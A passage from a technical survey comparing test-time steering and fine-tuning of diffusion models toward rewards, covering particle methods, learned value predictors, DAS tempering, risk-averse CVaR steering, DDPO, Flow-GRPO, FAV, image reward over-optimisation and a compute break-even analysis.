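Singhal and colleagues also steered an unconditional ImageNet model towards requested classes, using four particles and gradient-guided proposals. Scoring the predicted clean sample with the difference potential, as the Twisted Diffusion Sampler does, gave an average class probability of 0.59. Scoring with a classifier trained on noisy images instead gave 0.88. Switching to the max potential raised the first figure to 0.65 and left the second unchanged, so the choice of potential mattered less once the scores were accurate. However, the noise-trained classifier also supplied the gradient, so the experiment does not isolate its effect on resampling.

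The toxicity test on SSD-LM does isolate it, because those runs used no gradient. With eight particles, a learned predictor raised the share of samples that the held-out classifier flagged as toxic from 29.7% to 38.0%. Training the predictor required 26,000 toxic and 26,000 non-toxic texts, and that many examples may be hard to collect for a rarer property. Using more particles was an effective alternative, since eight particles without the learned predictor reached 29.7%, compared with 19.6% for four particles with it.

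*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* reduces the compute needed to train such predictors for images. It joins the first layers of the diffusion model, which already process noisy images, to the last layers of an existing reward model. The combined network then needs only a short round of training to predict the clean image's reward from the noisy image. This takes about 10 hours on one graphics card for 512×512 images.

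On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with HPSv2 as the reward, the GenEval score was 0.62 for plain steering, 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.69 for steering with the stitched predictor. Some of that gain comes from letting each particle try several next states and keep the best, which is possible because the stitched predictor takes less compute to score each state. The method needs access to the reward model's layers, so it cannot be used with a docking program or an outside service. Those would require a predictor trained on scored examples.

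### When reward calls are the main cost

Comparisons with equal numbers of particles favour steering when the reward is slow to compute, because steering calls the reward at every resampling step. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget*, Kalisz, Simons and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method the same total number of reward calls. They steered Boltz-2, a diffusion model that predicts protein structures, on the protein calmodulin. The reward measured similarity to the known structure on a scale from 0 to 1, as a stand-in for a slow simulation or laboratory test. Each method returned one structure for every ten reward calls. With 20 calls, for example, steering could score two particles ten times each, while best-of-N could score 20 structures once each and return the best two.

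Best-of-N had an average similarity of about 0.60 at every budget. Feynman-Kac steering reached about 0.55 with 20 calls and was not competitive with budgets of up to 100 calls. It outperformed best-of-N from 200 calls onward and reached about 0.73 with 1,000. At the larger budgets, it generally did better with fewer particles and more frequent resampling.

A third method did better still, levelling off at about 0.81. It mixes the starting noise of several good samples and uses a Gaussian process to search for the best mixture. It was the only method to improve clearly on best-of-N with 100 calls or fewer. Kalisz and colleagues tested a second protein with a different reward and concluded that no method was best across all budgets and rewards. For a simulator that takes hours per run, though, their calmodulin results favour searching the starting noise, with best-of-N as the simpler fallback.

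## Over-optimisation, diversity and cost compared with fine-tuning

Researchers mostly compare steering methods by how high a reward they reach, but a reward model usually only approximates what the user wants. Beyond some point, its score can keep rising while the samples get worse or more alike. This problem, called over-optimisation or reward hacking, affects both steering and its main alternative, fine-tuning, which trains the base model on the reward until ordinary sampling produces high scores.

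### How a higher score can mean lower quality

The measured reward is r = q + e, where q is the true quality of a sample and e is the reward model's error. If q and e are jointly Gaussian under the base model, tilting by exp(λr) raises the average of q by λ(Var(q) + Cov(q, e)) and the average of e by λ(Var(e) + Cov(q, e)). When the errors are independent of quality and have the same variance, half of the gain in reward is a gain in quality. If the reward model instead tends to overrate poor samples, with Var(q) = 1, Var(e) = 4 and Cov(q, e) = −1.5, tilting with λ = 1 raises the average reward by 2 but lowers the average quality by 0.5.

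This calculation involves no gradient, so it also applies to best-of-N and particle resampling, which favour samples with a high r and therefore favour large errors. Gradients add a second problem because they can push a sample into regions where the base model rarely generates samples and the reward model had little training data. Selecting among the base model's own samples reduces the second problem but not the first.

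In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) measured such errors on 202 pairs of images. One image in each pair had visible flaws, such as duplicated limbs, and the other had none. The aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image in 118 pairs, which is worse than guessing. ImageReward scored the flawless image higher in 133 pairs, while a reward based on an object detector gave both images the same score in 143.

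Janus-Pro, an image model that generates tokens instead of denoising, was also trained on several rewards. Training on the preference model HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours and worse agreement with the prompt. Training on an object detector improved agreement but lowered aesthetic quality. Combining the two rewards helped only partly, because neither reliably penalises distorted shapes.

### Held-out rewards and diversity measures

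The usual check for over-optimisation is a held-out reward, a score not used in steering or training. If the target reward rises while held-out rewards fall, the method is probably exploiting errors in the target reward. Diversity has to be measured separately, because nearly identical images can all score well. Two common measures are the average perceptual distance between pairs of images and the entropy of their CLIP features, which measures how widely the features spread.

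Comparisons are fairest at equal reward, because a method that barely raises the target reward has little chance to harm quality or diversity. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains every method to an aesthetic score close to 6.0 before comparing the other measures. The quality of its own method held up at scores below 7 but began to decline later in training. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) instead plots reward against diversity, which shows how much diversity is lost for each gain in reward.

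Held-out rewards can miss errors they share with the target reward. HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of CLIP trained on people's preferences between images, and the aesthetic score also uses CLIP features. Agreement among these three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a human judge.

### Tempered particles

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, propose DAS, a particle method similar to the Twisted Diffusion Sampler. The new element is tempering, which phases the reward in gradually. At step t, the particles aim for a distribution proportional to

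p_t(x_t) exp(κ_t λ r(x̂_0(x_t)))

where κ_t rises from 0 to 1. In most of the experiments, κ_t after k of the 100 steps was 1.008^k − 1, with a maximum of 1. That gives 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.49 after 50 and full strength after about 90, so the unreliable early estimates have little influence. The final target is still the tilted distribution. Kim, Kim and Park also prove that tempering never raises an upper bound on the variance of the results, although a lower bound on the variance would not by itself guarantee a lower variance.

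With PickScore as the target, held-out scores rose and diversity hardly suffered:

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With DAS | SDXL | With DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| HPSv2 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| CLIP entropy | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Pairwise distance | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.608 |

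When the target was the aesthetic score, four or eight particles with tempering were enough to score well on both that target and ImageReward. ImageReward was low without tempering, even with 32 particles.

DAS needs the reward's gradient, so for black-box rewards it fits a surrogate and refits it as new scores arrive. Kim, Kim and Park compared it with SEIKO, which uses the same kind of surrogate but fine-tunes the model on it. Each method could request 1,024 aesthetic scores:

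| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 | ImageReward | CLIP entropy | Pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO (fine-tuning) | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 38.5 | 0.51 |
| DAS (steering) | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 41.1 | 0.66 |

The target scores are close, so the large gap in ImageReward is good evidence that fine-tuning over-optimised more. A second test used JPEG file size, which has no gradient. With 4,096 reward evaluations, DAS reduced the average size from 116 to 71 kilobytes, while a fine-tuned model reached 84. The pairwise distance in this test was 0.62 for both.

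The phrase "without reward over-optimization" in the title is still too strong, because DAS aims for the tilted distribution, which itself gives extra weight to samples with erroneously high rewards. Its advantage is that it stays closer to that target. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same ideal solution, but it minimises KL(p_θ ‖ p_λ), where p_θ is the trained model's distribution. This divergence penalises the model only mildly for missing parts of the target. If the target has two equal, separate clusters and the model covers just one, the divergence is only log 2 ≈ 0.69. In tests with Gaussian clusters, the fine-tuned models missed clusters that DAS found.

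### Steering away from the worst outcomes

A good average can hide a few very bad samples, such as unstable molecules. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, therefore steer with an objective that includes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. Let the cost be c = −r, let δ be the share of outcomes that count as worst, and let ω between 0 and 1 set the degree of caution. The sampler minimises

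(1−ω) E[c] + ω CVaR(c) + (1/λ) KL

where the last term measures the divergence of the steered paths from the base model's. For a given threshold η, this is ordinary steering with a modified cost:

c_η = (1−ω) c + ω (η + max(c − η, 0)/δ)

With ω = 1, δ = 0.2 and η = 2, costs of 1 and 2 both count as 2, while a cost of 3 counts as 7. Reducing a sample's cost below 2 therefore has no benefit. Soft value-based decoding and sequential Monte Carlo can use the modified cost unchanged, and neither needs its gradient. A one-dimensional search finds η beforehand from samples of the base model. Each round compares the objective at two points and discards a third of the remaining interval.

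The guarantee limits the total variation distance between the sampler's output and its target, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. For ω = 1 and costs between l and u, the bound is

(λ/2) exp(λ(u−l)/δ) √T ε_V + λ ε_η / (4δ)

where ε_V is the error of the estimated values, in units of cost, and ε_η is the error of the threshold. Both errors shrink with more training samples. But the exponential factor can be enormous. In the synthetic test, with λ = 1 and δ = 0.2, the costs spanned at least 7.8, which makes the factor larger than 10¹⁶. A total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound says something only if ε_V is almost zero. The proof also assumes exact sampling from each steered step and a linear value model that can represent the true values, whereas the experiments drew a finite number of candidates and used neural networks.

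The experiments themselves were encouraging. On the synthetic data, the average cost of the worst fifth fell from 1.34 with ordinary soft value-based decoding to 1.02. For images of cats, Liang and Yu steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards small files and, separately, towards high aesthetic scores:

| Method | File-size reward, mean | File-size reward, worst fifth | Aesthetic score, mean | Aesthetic score, worst fifth |
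|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −96.0 | −123.4 | 5.88 | 5.46 |
| Soft value-based decoding | −73.0 | −89.7 | 5.92 | 5.52 |
| Risk-averse version | −67.1 | −78.4 | 5.93 | 5.53 |

The mean also improved, although the objective does not guarantee this. It may have improved because the modified cost multiplies differences above the threshold by five, which makes the steering stronger at the same λ. When Liang and Yu varied λ on synthetic data, they still found a better trade-off between bad outcomes and naturalness. However, the method protects against low measured rewards, so it does not protect against a flawed sample that the reward model overrates.

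### Denoising as a series of decisions

Fine-tuning can also work from reward scores alone. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat denoising as a series of decisions. The state is the noisy image x_t with its prompt, the action is the choice of x_{t−1}, and the reward arrives when the image is finished. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), follows the policy gradient

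∇_θ E[r(x_0)] = E[r(x_0) Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

where θ stands for the network's weights. Each step is Gaussian with mean μ_θ(x_t) and variance σ_t², so

∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = Jᵀ (x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t)) / σ_t²

where J is the matrix of derivatives of μ_θ with respect to the weights. The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t) is the random noise that the sampler drew at that step. If one subtracts the average reward first, the update moves the predicted mean towards this noise after a good run and away from it after a bad one. Backpropagation goes through the denoiser one step at a time and never through the reward.

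The basic version can use each batch of images for only one update, because its formula is valid only for images generated with the current weights. To reuse a batch, a second version multiplies each term by the ratio p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t), where p_old is the model that generated the batch. Clipping this ratio stops the model from moving too far from p_old.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which repeats the ordinary denoising training on generated images and gives high-reward images more weight. For the same number of reward evaluations, DDPO reached higher rewards on JPEG compressibility, JPEG incompressibility and the aesthetic score. The model learned to make files smaller by removing backgrounds and smoothing the rest of the image, and to make them larger by adding fine noise.

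Unlike steering, training can use easier prompts to improve a model's results on harder ones. In another experiment, the reward compared the prompt with a vision-language model's description of the image. The base model never succeeded at prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on those prompts alone would probably have achieved nothing. Its results on them improved because it also trained on easier prompts. But nearly all the images became more like cartoons or artwork, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues left over-optimisation to future work.

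### Flow-GRPO and its safeguards

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) brought this kind of training to flow models in *Flow-GRPO*. They make the deterministic steps random, as in rollover budget forcing, and generate 24 images for each prompt. They replace each image's raw reward with its advantage over its group, as in the gradient-free method of Dou and colleagues, but use it in a clipped update. Training images take 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40, which makes training more than four times faster. These images look rough, but their relative scores still provide a useful signal.

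One reward used for fine-tuning was GenEval's automatic check, which includes counting objects. If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the image shows three, the reward is 0.75. Training on this check raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, and its counting score from 0.50 to 0.95. Some of the skill carried over to larger counts, as accuracy on prompts for five or six objects rose from 0.13 to 0.48 after training on two to four.

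Liu and colleagues ran the same training with and without a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured image quality on a separate set of prompts, partly with DeQA, a model that detects visual distortions:

| Model | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Trained without KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
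| Trained with KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |

This is direct evidence that over-optimisation can occur without the reward's gradient. Both trained models have the same GenEval score, and the damage shows only in the other measures. When PickScore was the reward, training without the penalty preserved image quality, but different starting noise gave nearly identical images. The penalty prevented this loss of variety but required longer training.

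Liu and colleagues concluded that very little reward hacking remained, but later work found more. *GDRO* (2026) reported that training FLUX.1 on a text-rendering reward made the text so large that it dominated the image and other details disappeared. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that a model trained with a faster version of Flow-GRPO inserted people into scenes and drifted towards an animation style late in training. The KL penalty and clipping delayed these effects.

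*OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor to Flow-GRPO, aims to speed up training by storing good denoising runs and reusing them in later updates, with a correction for how the model has changed since. It matched or beat Flow-GRPO with 34.2% of the training steps on average. Flow-GRPO already scores 0.95 on GenEval, so there is little room to show further progress on that benchmark.

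Other successors add safeguards. *NormGuard* (2026) describes several, including GRPO-Guard, which normalises the probability ratios and reweights the gradients, and Pref-GRPO, which replaces absolute scores with comparisons between pairs of images. GARDO adapts the regularisation strength during training and accounts for diversity.

### Training few-step generators

DDPO and Flow-GRPO rely on a series of random denoising steps, which a one-step generator does not have. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, offer a method called FAV that needs only samples. It draws a batch from the generator and computes a shift for each sample x by averaging over the samples x′ in the batch:

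φ(x) = E[k(x′, x) (∇log p(x′) + λ∇r(x′)) + ∇_{x′} k(x′, x)]

Here k measures the similarity between samples and is largest when they are close together. The term with log p pulls the samples towards the base model's distribution, and FAV estimates it from reference samples. The reward term pulls them towards higher scores, and the last term pushes them apart, which protects diversity. Training then adjusts the generator so that the same noise produces x + φ(x).

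The black-box variant, FAV-B, replaces ∇r with a zeroth-order estimate. On a four-step image model, it outperformed KL-penalised Flow-GRPO on JPEG compressibility and incompressibility, and trained about 1.5 times as fast. File size responds to almost any change in an image, so these tests do not show how well FAV-B would handle a count that does not change when the image changes slightly.

Lee and colleagues used the exact gradient of the aesthetic score and compared the trained model, FAV, with methods that search during sampling. FAV took 0.1 seconds per image, excluding training, and reached an aesthetic score of 6.61. Best-of-256 took 28.6 seconds and reached 5.68, and a gradient-based search over the starting noise took 17.9 seconds and reached 6.52. FAV also had the highest ImageReward score, but its images were less varied by one of two measures, at 0.75 compared with 0.82 for best-of-256.

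### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Fine-tuning pays its main cost once per reward, while steering pays extra for every sample. Let F be the computing time for fine-tuning without its reward calls, and R the number of reward calls it makes. An ordinary sample takes time c. A steered sample takes b times as long and also needs m reward calls, each of which takes time τ. If both approaches give equally good samples, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

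N = (F + Rτ) / ((b−1)c + mτ)

samples. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose fine-tuning takes 1,000 hours on one graphics card and 100,000 reward calls. An ordinary sample takes 4 seconds, and steering takes four times as long and makes 20 reward calls. If the reward takes almost no time, the break-even point is 3,600,000 / 12 = 300,000 samples. If each call takes a minute, it drops to about 7,900, because steering repeats its 20 slow calls for every sample.

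Steering still takes far less computation for a small job. With the same slow reward, 100 steered designs need 2,000 calls, or about 33 hours of simulation, while fine-tuning needs 69 days of simulation before it produces the first design. Steering also adapts more easily when the reward changes. Kim, Kim and Park changed the balance between aesthetic score and prompt agreement without any training, and this gave better trade-offs than blending models fine-tuned for each reward.

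### Whether steering beats fine-tuning

The break-even formula assumes equal quality, which is hard to establish. In a 2025 comparison by Singhal and colleagues, steering and best-of-four both beat fine-tuned models on GenEval. But the fine-tuned models had been trained on other rewards with methods older than Flow-GRPO, and steering with four particles used about four times the sampling compute.

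Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 is much higher than the 0.55 to 0.65 of the steered models in that comparison, but comparing them is no fairer, because Flow-GRPO used a newer base model and trained on GenEval's own check, while ImageReward guided the steering. Steering with a stitched predictor scored 0.69 on the same base model as Flow-GRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but that score is not comparable either, because its reward was HPSv2.

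The comparison of DAS with SEIKO comes closer to a convincing test, because both used the same base model, reward and number of scores. Steering did better on held-out rewards and diversity, but SEIKO is not a recent reinforcement learning method, and DAS used four particles per image. In the FAV results, training did better than search on few-step models. A convincing test would give steering and a method like Flow-GRPO the same base model, reward and total computing time, then compare held-out scores at equal reward.

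Users can also combine the two approaches. If fine-tuning has produced the distribution p(x_0) exp(λ_1 r(x_0)) / Z, steering the fine-tuned model with strength λ_2 targets the base model tilted by λ_1 + λ_2. Fine-tuning makes rare high-reward samples more common, so steering has to shift the distribution less than it would from the base model. But if both steps use the same flawed reward, the combination also exploits its errors more strongly. It may make more sense to fine-tune for a lasting goal, such as correct object counts, and steer for goals that change from task to task. This works only if the fine-tuned model stays diverse, because resampling can't improve the results when all the particles look the same.
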